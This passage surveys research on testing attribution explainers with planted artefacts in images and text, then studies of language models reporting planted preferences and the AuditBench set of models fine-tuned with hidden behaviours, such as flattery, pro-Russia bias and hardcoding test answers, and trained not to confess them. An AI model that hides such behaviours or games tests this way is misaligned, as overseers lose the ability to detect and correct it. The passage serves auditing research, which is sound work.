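Next, the experimenter alters each image according to its new label, using a list of alterations $m_1, \dots, m_L$ that can include leaving the image alone. The choice of alteration can be fixed for each label or partly random, as long as the altered images predict the new labels with accuracy above $p^*$. In the simplest version, every positive image gets a watermark and every negative image stays unchanged, so a network that detects the watermark can reach 100% accuracy.

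Any model with expected accuracy above $p^*$ must be using something the alterations changed. The argument doesn't depend on the model's architecture or on the explainer under test.

A real test set is finite, so a model that ignores the mark could still beat the ceiling by luck. For $N$ test images, the probability that such a model reaches an accuracy of $p$ or more is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor Np \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

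With 200 test images, $r = 0.5$ and an accuracy of 95%, this is the chance of getting at least 190 heads in 200 tosses of a fair coin, which is about $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$. At $r = 0.8$, the same accuracy has a probability of about one in a billion. The bound is much less useful for weak models. At $r = 0.5$, a model that ignores the mark has about a 9% chance of getting at least 110 of the 200 images right, so an accuracy of 55% is not good evidence that a model uses the mark.

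### Where a correct map can put its attribution

The effective region of an alteration is the set of input features it changes. If $q(m_l, x)$ is the image $x$ after alteration $m_l$, then

$$\phi_l(x) = \{\, i : [q(m_l, x)]_i \neq x_i \,\}$$

The joint effective region is the union of these sets over all the alterations, $\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$. Explainers should put their attribution inside this region, which includes parts that the image's own alteration left untouched.

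This is because a missing mark can be a legitimate reason for a prediction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which positive images have a watermark on the top edge and negative images on the bottom edge. A network can classify every image correctly using the top edge alone. It then classifies an image with a bottom watermark as negative because the top edge is empty. A faithful map highlights the empty top edge, but a test that accepted only the bottom edge would count the map as wrong. The same holds when only one class has a mark, as with the dogs that appeared only in bamboo forests.

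The joint region also prevents outlines from leaking information, because the pixels outside it are identical whether or not the experimenter planted the mark.

When the position of a watermark varies, the region has to cover every place where the watermark could appear. The region can then be much larger than the watermark, and the test cannot penalise a map that highlights the wrong part of the region.

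### Measuring attribution inside the region

Attr% is the share of an explainer's total attribution that falls on a set of features $F$. With $D$ features in all and a score $s_i$ for each,

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Attr% uses absolute values, so evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. If four pixels have scores of 0.6, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the region consists of the first two, Attr% is 0.8. For a map of random scores, Attr% is about equal to the region's share of the image, so an Attr% of 0.4 is no better than chance if the region covers 40% of the image.

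Zhou and colleagues require Attr% to be close to 1 for a set of features that contains everything the model uses. For features that carry no information about the label, such as a white border around randomly chosen images, Attr% should fall towards 0 as the model becomes more accurate.

A low Attr% can come from a map that misses the mark or from one that shows it clearly on a noisy background. Suppose the region covers 10% of the image, every pixel inside it scores 1, and every pixel outside it scores 0.1. The mark would be easy to spot, but because the background covers nine times as many pixels, Attr% is only $0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09)$, or 53%.

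### How much credit the mark deserves

At $r = 0.5$, a nearly perfect model has to rely almost entirely on the mark, so Attr% should be close to 1. At higher $r$, the original picture can contribute too, and there is no standard answer for how much. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value to set a minimum for Attr%.

Let $F_M$ be the features inside the region and $F_O$ the original features outside it. Let $a(F)$ be the model's expected accuracy when only the features in $F$ are available. With two players, the Shapley value averages what the mark adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

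$$v(F_M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,a(F_M) - a(\varnothing) + a(F_M \cup F_O) - a(F_O)\,\big]$$

For a model with accuracy $p$ and two equally common classes, $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$, since guessing is all that remains. The full input gives $a(F_M \cup F_O) = p$. The mark alone also gives $a(F_M) = p$, because it determines the label. The original features alone cannot beat the ceiling, so $a(F_O) \le r$ for $r \ge 0.5$. Substituting these values gives

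$$v(F_M) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(2p - r - 0.5)$$

The two Shapley values add up to $p - 0.5$, the total gain over guessing. Dividing by this total turns the bound into a share:

$$\frac{v(F_M)}{v(F_M) + v(F_O)} \ge \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

For a perfect classifier, $p = 1$ and the right-hand side becomes $1.5 - r$. At $r = 0.8$, the mark should get at least 70% of the credit and the original picture at most 30%. If the classifier's accuracy is 95%, the minimum drops to 67%.

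| Retention probability $r$ | Best accuracy without the mark | Minimum share for the mark (perfect classifier) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the labels are intact and the design is the same as in the bird-and-dog data. High accuracy therefore no longer proves that the network uses the mark, but the formula still assigns the mark half the credit. If the network used only the bird, a correct map would give the mark no credit.

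The bound can also be too strict at lower values of $r$. Let $a$ be $+1$ or $-1$ for the original species and $b$ be $+1$ or $-1$ for the presence or absence of the mark, and suppose a classifier predicts "positive" whenever $a + 1.5b > 0$. The mark always outweighs the species, so this classifier is perfect for every $r$. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, integrated gradients and Shapley averaging give the mark $1.5/2.5$, or 60%, of the credit for the score. This describes the formula correctly but falls below the 70% minimum at $r = 0.8$, because the minimum comes from dividing the accuracy over the whole dataset, while the two methods divide the score for a single image.

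Zhou and colleagues say that any decrease in Attr% with rising $r$ would be reasonable, and they leave open whether the Shapley value is the right definition here. The results at $r = 0.5$ are firmer because they depend on the accuracy ceiling, not on which definition is chosen.

### Bird photographs with planted artefacts

The image experiments simulate a network that seems superhuman at a hard task but actually relies on an accident of data collection. Zhou and colleagues found the four pairs of bird species that a ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, confused most often in an existing dataset. One pair was common terns and Forster's terns. They then collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr and set aside 100 per species for testing, giving 200 test images per pair.

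They planted five kinds of artefact, each of which could plausibly slip into a real dataset:

| Artefact | What it changes | Range of visibility tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur | Everything outside a central circle | Blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Dimming | A central circle, darkest in the middle | Brightness reduced by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Hue shift | The colours in a vertical stripe | Hue shifted by 0.05 to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
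| Noise | Random pixels in a vertical stripe | 2% to 10% of the pixels replaced |
| Watermark | "IMG" and four random digits, somewhere inside a rectangle | Font size of 7 to 15 pixels |

The explainers were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. The SHAP version estimated Shapley values from gradients, not with the Kernel SHAP regression.

They trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species with a random artefact, using $r = 0.5$ and altering only the positive images. The main test included only the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. By the binomial bound, there is no realistic chance that any of these networks ignored its artefact.

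None of the five explainers consistently put nearly all its attribution inside the region. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A random map would get 40%, but 31% of SHAP's attribution still went to pixels that could not have helped the network predict the label. SHAP's success also depended heavily on the kind of artefact, and someone using it on an ordinary network wouldn't know which kind to expect.

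A network with 95% accuracy may sometimes respond to other features. Zhou and colleagues consider this effect too small to account for the explainers' poor results, since it can apply to at most the 5% of images that the network gets wrong.

The explainers located a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing. One likely reason is that the networks learned to detect the watermark and to predict "negative" by default when they found none. Another is that LIME tests segments of an image by greying them out. Greying out a segment that contains a watermark hides it, and the prediction changes. Greying out an empty patch of sky does not create a watermark, so LIME cannot show that a watermark there would have changed the prediction. Such a map for a negative prediction may therefore mislead people about the reason for it.

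### Training progress, visibility and retained labels

The next test follows the same networks through training. At $r = 0.5$, a network can only become more accurate by making better use of the artefact, so Attr% should rise with test accuracy. It did for SHAP with the watermark, but the trend was slight or noisy for other combinations of explainer and artefact.

To test the effect of visibility, Zhou and colleagues trained another 100 networks in groups of five. Within a group, the artefact and its region stayed the same and only its visibility changed, for example through a larger font. If the network uses the artefact, a good explainer should find it at every level of visibility. Faint artefacts matter most in practice, because people can see the obvious ones by browsing the data. SHAP's score on watermarks increased with the font size, so it was least helpful on the faint watermarks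 that people are most likely to miss. The other combinations of explainer and artefact showed no consistent trend, and no explainer was reliable on faint artefacts.

The last image experiment varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1. It used 120 networks, one for each combination of five artefacts, six values of $r$ and four pairs of species. Two pairs were of similar species and two were of distinct ones, such as common tern and fish crow. All the networks passed 95% accuracy. SHAP's attribution to the watermark clearly decreased as $r$ rose. The plain gradient also stayed within the predicted range for watermarks, but only on images that had one. The other artefacts did not show this pattern, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

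The explainers should have given the artefact less credit when the species were distinct, since a network can tell a tern from a crow more easily than it can tell two species of tern apart. No clear difference appeared. This is weaker evidence against the explainers than the main test, because nobody checked how much each network used the bird. The networks could have relied on the artefact alone at every value of $r$, in which case a constant Attr% near 1 would have been correct.

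### Attention weights on beer reviews

The same procedure works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave each of 12,000 beer reviews a random positive or negative label and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Only the articles then predict the label, although no person would take them as evidence of a good or bad review.

The first model used attention, a mechanism that combines the words of a text into one vector by a weighted average. If $h_i$ is the model's vector for word $i$ and $q$ is a learned vector, the weights are

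$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(b_i)}{\sum_j \exp(b_j)}, \qquad b_i = q \cdot \tanh(\mathrm{Linear}(h_i))$$

and the model makes its prediction from $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so it is tempting to read them as attributions.

The model was more than 97% accurate, but only 8.6% of its attention went to articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, so spreading attention evenly over the review would have given them almost as much. In some reviews, articles received more attention than the words next to them, but larger variations across the review obscured these local peaks.

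In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues added decoys. They split each review in the middle, changed the articles in one half according to the label, and changed all the articles in the other half to a single randomly chosen article. These decoys look just like the useful articles but have nothing to do with the label. In the dataset called CN, the useful articles are in the first half of each review, and in NC they are in the second. For the useful articles and the decoys, the table compares each group's share of the words with its average share of the attention over 11 training runs. The rest of the attention went to other words.

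| Dataset | Group of words | Share of words | Average attention | Standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No decoys | Useful articles | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 points |
| CN | Useful articles | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 points |
| CN | Decoy articles | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 points |
| NC | Useful articles | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 points |
| NC | Decoy articles | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 points |

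On NC, the decoys received slightly more attention than the useful articles. On CN, the variation between runs was larger than the average. The first CN model attended only to the useful articles, which would have looked like a clear success, but the pattern did not persist across ten more models. All these models were more than 97% accurate, so the differences in attention had little to do with accuracy.

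The architecture may partly explain how the model can be accurate while giving articles low attention weights. Before the attention step, a recurrent network processes the review in both directions, so the vector at "beer" can already contain information about the preceding article. The model could therefore use the article by attending to "beer", but a person who saw "beer" highlighted would still draw the wrong conclusion.

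### Rationale models

In a rationale model, a selector picks some words from the text, and a classifier makes its prediction from those words only. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions, one that trains the selector by reinforcement learning and one that replaces the yes-or-no choice of each word with a continuous approximation. They trained both to select a target share of the words.

Since these models select words instead of scoring them, Attr% would be easy to cheat by selecting everything. The test uses precision and recall instead. If $F$ is the set of selected words and $F_C$ the set of useful articles, then

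$$\mathrm{Precision} = \frac{|F \cap F_C|}{|F|}, \qquad \mathrm{Recall} = \frac{|F \cap F_C|}{|F_C|}$$

Articles make up 7.9% of the words, so the best precision and recall a selector can reach depend on how many words it picks. One that picks 7% of the words can have a precision of 1, but its recall can't exceed $7/7.9$, or 0.89. One that picks 15% can find every article, but its precision can't exceed $7.9/15$, or 0.53.

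Without decoys, both models came very close to these limits at selection rates from 7% to 15%, except for the continuous model at the lowest rate. That model tended to select the first few words of every review, though it still included some articles. All the models, including this one, were more than 97% accurate.

The models performed worse with decoys. At selection rates from 3% to 9%, they still selected almost only articles, but these included decoys. The reinforcement-learning model in particular missed useful articles while selecting decoys, and its precision fell markedly below the highest possible. At a rate of 3%, there were enough useful articles to fill the selection, so perfect precision was possible. At 9%, the highest possible precision was 0.46 for CN and 0.42 for NC, so the lower precision there partly reflects the target rate.

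Zhou and colleagues consider a selected decoy more misleading than another superfluous word, because it suggests that articles in both halves of the review matter. A rationale model's classifier can use only the selected words, but it doesn't necessarily use all of them.

### What the accuracy ceiling cannot settle

The ceiling shows that a network needs the planted region to be accurate, but not that its output is insensitive to everything else. A network trained on random labels may have memorised some of its training birds, and feathers in a test image may still change its class score without changing the predicted class. A gradient map that shows this sensitivity is correct about the score. Requiring an Attr% of exactly 1 therefore suits explanations of accuracy better than explanations of a score. An Attr% no higher than the region's share of the image is much stronger evidence against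 an explainer than an Attr% of 0.9.

Planted artefacts are also simpler than most of the features people care about. An explainer that finds a watermark could still fail on a tumour or an unusual wing shape. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features. They also note that artefacts much like theirs have turned up in popular datasets.

A high Attr% is also open to doubt, because an explainer could highlight a watermark just because it is conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In a second version, it appeared on half of each, and a third had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three.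 The table gives the area under the ROC curve as a percentage. This is the probability that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, which would be 50% if the network were guessing.

| Training data | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informative watermark | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
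| Uninformative watermark | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row used the watermark, since they lost 13 points when it no longer matched the class. Clark and colleagues then ran five explainers, including integrated gradients and a gradient version of SHAP, on test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

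Networks that had never seen a watermark are an imperfect control for testing the explainers. They did worse on watermarked images, so the watermark affected their output and should have received some attribution. The networks trained with an uninformative watermark are a better control, since their results barely changed. Even they might have used the watermark, because a feature can help a network interpret the rest of the picture without predicting the label itself. Because the labels were intact, the networks in the top row relied only partly on the watermark. Random labels would sharpen the contrast between the two kinds of network.

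Salience also can't explain all the results of the bird experiments. SHAP's attribution to the watermark increased as the networks learned, although the test images stayed the same, and decreased as the original labels became more informative. But its increase with font size is what a conspicuous mark would produce. A second network would help separate the effect of salience from that of the network's reliance on the mark, as it did in the hospital-tag study. It would have to be trained on the original labels, with the mark on randomly chosen images, because if the labels were random too, there would be nothing to learn. An explainer would then pass only if it gave the mark much more attribution in the network that needs it to predict the labels.

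### Dry runs on medical images

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explainer before relying on it. The developer first trains a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checks that the explainer highlights that feature, and only then applies the explainer to the real model. Yilun Zhou told MIT News that people who use these methods to argue that a model works correctly should first make sure the methods themselves work correctly.

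Other papers describe similar tests. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) alters certain points in half of each user's samples in a mouse-behaviour dataset and leaves the other half unchanged, so that the alteration is the only difference between the two classes. If the samples are chosen at random, this is equivalent to $r = 0.5$. *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms* describes networks deliberately overfitted to a green square in a fixed corner of traffic-sign images.

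Rattenberry (2022), in *Evaluation of Feature Attribution Methods in Interpretable Machine Learning*, applied label reassignment to chest X-rays from a COVID-19 database. For each experiment, Rattenberry took two of the three original groups (COVID-19, viral pneumonia and no disease), reassigned their labels with $r = 0.5$, and put a watermark on the images in the new positive class. X-rays often contain text, such as an operator's signature, so the artefact is realistic.

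The explainers were Grad-CAM and four related methods. Grad-CAM uses one weight for an entire feature map, while Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM weight each position in the map separately. Eigen-CAM takes the main pattern in the network's activations and ignores the predicted class. Full-Grad combines gradients from all the network's layers, including the contributions of its bias terms.

Rattenberry kept only the brightest part of each map and compared it with the rectangle containing the watermark. The comparison used intersection over union (the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover), averaged over ten images. The table shows the best result at any brightness threshold for four trained networks, with their highest validation accuracy.

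| Explainer | ResNet-34, above 97.5% | ResNet-34, 98.5% | VGG-16, 100% | VGG-16, 55% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Full-Grad | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

Full-Grad scored best in every column. The measure penalises the other methods because a coarse map can't closely match a small rectangle, even when it is centred on the right spot. Choosing the best threshold afterwards inflates every method's score, because a doctor with an ordinary X-ray would not know which threshold to use.

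The second column is the most worrying. This network reached 98.5% accuracy after two passes through the training data, so it must have been using the watermark. But the maps from every method except Full-Grad highlighted other parts of the X-ray, particularly the border between the spine and the lung. A radiologist could easily mistake that for a medical reason for the prediction, although the random labels had made the anatomy useless for predicting them. Full-Grad's map barely overlapped the watermark. Rattenberry suggests that the methods may have trouble with marks near the edge of the image, such as this one.

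In the last column, the network's accuracy was 55% on 200 validation images. A network that ignored the watermark could reach this by luck, especially since it was the best result over 50 passes. Full-Grad still highlighted the watermark, which Rattenberry counts in the method's favour, but no ground truth exists for this network. Full-Grad may have detected a weak reliance on the watermark or responded to conspicuous white text.

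## Planted words and planted decision rules in language models

In the beer-review experiments, every review had a random label, so the model had nothing to learn except the planted articles. Classifiers in real use have usually learned some genuine evidence as well as a shortcut. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) imitates this by keeping the original texts and labels and adding a smaller number of altered texts. The model then learns an ordinary task along with a planted rule that overrides it. The paper's motivating example is a film-review classifier that largely ignores the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

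### Three word shortcuts

The planted words are new to the model's vocabulary, so they have no learned meaning before training. Two of them, #0 and #1, stand for the two classes.

| Shortcut | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Single word | #0 means class 0, and #1 means class 1 |
| Word in context | The same, but only if a third planted word is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | Both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first gives the class |

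To make an altered text, Bastings and colleagues copy a random text from the dataset, choose a class at random, insert the planted words at random positions, and set the label to that class. The altered texts make the dataset 20% larger. For the two-word rules, they also insert just one of the planted words into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that a single planted word does not predict the label.

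They check that the model learned the rule with a test set made only of altered texts. The classes in this set are random with respect to the original wording, so a model that ignores the planted words can reach at most 50% accuracy. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, while models trained on the mixed data all scored at least 99.7%. On ordinary texts, the planted rule lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

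These checks can't confirm that a model learned the word-in-context rule, because every text in the altered test set contains the context word. A model that relied only on #0 and #1 would also score 100%. Some training texts contain only one planted word, which discourages this simpler rule, but Bastings and colleagues don't report how the models treat such texts. If a model had learned the simpler rule, an explainer that highlighted only #0 would be right but would get half marks.

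### From one sentence to a score

Take the positive review "a gripping and funny film" and the ordered-pair rule. Suppose the random choice puts #0 first. The altered text could then be "a #0 gripping and #1 funny film", with the label "negative", and a model that has learned the rule answers "negative" despite the praise. Here are invented attributions from two explainers for that answer:

| Word | Explainer A | Explainer B |
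| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| #0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| gripping | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| and | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| #1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| funny | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| film | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The score is precision, as for the rationale models, but the selected words are now the $k$ words with the highest attributions, where $k$ is the number of planted words in the shortcut. With $k = 2$, explainer A's top words are #0 and #1, so it scores 1 on this sentence. Explainer B's are #0 and "funny", so it scores 0.5. Bastings and colleagues average this score over the test set. They also record how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find every planted word, which is 2 for A and 3 for B.

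Explainer B may still be right about the model. Its scores have no sign, like gradient magnitudes, and the model's output may well be sensitive to "funny" because the word counts against the answer. Precision only measures whether a developer who reads the top of the list would see the whole shortcut.

### The best explainer depends on the model

A language model represents each word as a vector of several hundred numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a vector, which the explainer has to reduce to a single score. It can take the gradient's Euclidean length, or it can multiply each component by the matching component of the word's own vector and add up the products, a method called gradient times input. Bastings and colleagues compared both methods with integrated gradients and LIME on two classifiers, an LSTM (a recurrent network) that read the text in both directions and BERT, a transformer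 network pretrained on a large amount of text.

The table gives precision on two sets of film reviews. The short ones average 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the long ones are about ten times as long. The baseline for integrated gradients was the vector for an unknown word on the LSTM and the vector for a masked word on BERT.

| Model and explainer | Short, single | Short, context | Short, ordered | Long, single | Long, context | Long, ordered |
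| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
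| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The length of the gradient is almost perfect on BERT but the worst choice on the LSTM for most of the two-word rules. Gradient times input is much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Success with a single planted word is a poor guide to success with harder rules, since gradient times input on the LSTM falls from 1.00 to 0.35 when the long reviews need a context word.

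An explainer that always found one planted word and never the other would have a precision of 0.50 on the context rule, as the gradient did. The gradient apparently missed a word that the LSTM responded to, because LIME, which works by removing words, usually ranked both planted words at the top for the short reviews. Finding only one word could have been correct if the LSTM had learned the simpler rule.

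Seemingly minor details mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length can let positive and negative components cancel. On BERT, this cut precision for a single word in short reviews from 0.99 to about 0.42. On the same test, the precision of integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.29 when the baseline was zeros instead of the mask vector. A paper that reports a poor result for "gradients" on text may therefore have tested only one weak version of the method.

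Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient's length to BERT users who want to know whether a simple combination of words could determine the label. Results on a third dataset, of toxic Wikipedia comments, support this, with precision of at least 0.99 for all three rules. However, they trained each model only once, and the attention experiments on beer reviews showed how much an explanation can vary between equally accurate training runs. Unlike ordinary words, the planted words were also new to the model in this training, and their gradients might be large for that reason alone. A second model trained with the same words placed at random in both classes would be a useful control, as with the watermarks.

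### Asking the model for its own weights

Planted rules can also test how accurately a large language model describes its own decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Each character makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.

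The rule behind each character's choices is a set of five weights $w_i$, drawn at random between −100 and 100. If $a_i$ is an option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the character chooses the option with the higher

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i a_i$$

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 90 for ceiling height, and two condos are equal in everything else. Condo A has rescaled values of 0.9 and 0.4, so these two attributes contribute $-54 + 36 = -18$. Condo B has 0.2 and 0.3, which gives $-12 + 27 = 15$, so Macbeth chooses B. The training data contain the two condos and the choice, but not the weights. Training uses 50 such choices per character, or 5,000 in total.

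Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the model adopts exactly these weights, so Plunkett and colleagues gave each model 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it was using. They then asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, in separate conversations where it could not see its own choices. The model also could not guess the weights from common sense, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

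| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted weights and weights in use | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights in use and the model's report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights in use and the report of the model before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights in use and the report after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The second row is the main result. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they are informative but would often mislead someone who relied on a single reported weight. The third row confirms that the original models could not have guessed the answers.

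For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models further on the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The improvement can't come from memorising answers, since the test characters' weights never appeared in training. Some of it may come from learning to use the scale from −100 to 100, which would make the reports more accurate without improving the models' access to their decisions.

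The training also carried over to 100 new characters with no planted weights. The models chose for these characters based on their existing assumptions, for instance about which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlation between the weights they used and the ones they reported rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for planted weights because, here, common sense can help a model report its weights. A model that knows what people usually want in a cereal can use that knowledge for both the choice and the report, without the report depending on the choice.

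Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models introspect. Learning the choices might also have taught the models to describe themselves correctly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the same objection, that a model could report accurately by retrieving a stored fact about its preferences, without monitoring the process that produces its decision.

### The same choices with good and bad reports

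Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the design on Qwen3, a family of models with openly available weights. Models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the planted weights and the weights they used. But in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reported and actual weights was negative. Atkinson and colleagues have only a speculative explanation for this.

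A tuned version of the largest model learned to make choices using the planted weights long before it could accurately report the weights it was using. At training step 1,000, the weights it used had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training included no reports. Checking only the choices would have missed the large improvement in the reports. The delay did not appear in Google's Gemma-4 models.

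Where the preferences are planted in the network seems to affect how faithfully the model reports them. In the 40-layer model with 14 billion parameters, training all the layers gave unfaithful reports, while training only the first 10, 15 or 20 gave much better ones. Training only later layers did not help, so training fewer weights can't explain the improvement. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language mechanisms to read it.

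They then looked for a way to recognise faithful reports without knowing the right answer. They trained 32 pairs of small add-on networks, called adapters, each on the choices of one new character. Both adapters in a pair led to good choices, but only one led to faithful reports. They used integrated gradients to score how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

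The scores come from an explainer, so they also need checking. Atkinson and colleagues kept only the parts that scored highest on one task, switched off the rest, and tested the adapter on the other task. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same effect, so choosing and reporting do share more of the network in those adapters. But the similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score is weak evidence about any one model. Finding shared parts also doesn't rule out the objection about memory, because a stored preference that the model looks up for both tasks would produce the same pattern.

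### Hidden behaviours for auditors to find

Fine-tuning can also plant behaviours that nobody could write as a formula, such as a bias toward one country's interests. Researchers call a model trained this way a model organism, and they use it to test whether interpretability tools help an investigator identify the behaviour without being told what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 of these models, mainly for comparing tools. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For instance, one model flatters every user, and another favours Russia in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and others from synthetic documents that describe it. All of them then received further training not to confess the behaviour, using one of two methods. The simpler method trained the models on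 answers without a confession. The other, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

The investigator is another language model that can always chat with the target. In most runs it also has one of 12 tools or sets of tools. A run succeeds if one of the investigator's predictions matches the planted behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group (synthetic documents and the simpler training against confession) and 22.2% on the hardest (demonstrations and KTO). On the hardest group, it did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

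Some tools made a large difference on particular models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activations into features that people can label, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations. It succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that don't use the network's activations. One gives the model the start of many different answers, and the other gives it fragments of plain text to continue.

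These figures measure the tool and the investigator together. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the sparse autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, the right area, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Low precision in the word experiments counts directly against the explainer's ranking, but this failure doesn't mean that the tool was unfaithful. In this respect, AuditBench is closer to the user studies of attribution maps than to a measurement of where the attribution went.

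### What else the training changed

Fine-tuning a language model to plant one behaviour may also introduce others that nobody intended. Fine-tuning doesn't produce a list of these changes, whereas a program can list every pixel that changes when an experimenter adds a watermark to a photograph. An investigator who finds an unintended behaviour has found something real, but the finding is scored as a miss because it doesn't match the planted behaviour.

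This happened in the first version of AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of investigations and found that in about 20% of them the target model continued past its own answer and invented the user's reply. Almost all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. A bug in the data had caused an average of 11.2% of the training pairs to present a user's message as the correct output. They fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In a targeted test of the worst model, the rate fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6% after retraining.

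Less obvious side effects remained. In a check of three retrained models, instruction-following performance was 95.4% of the original model's. The models also sometimes invented facts they could not know, wandered off topic or produced inappropriate content. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not remove the quirks Llama had before this training.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a valid model organism should reliably show the planted behaviour and keep the general abilities of the model it came from. It surveys earlier studies and finds that they usually report how often the planted behaviour appears, but seldom whether the model can still hold an ordinary conversation.

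### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

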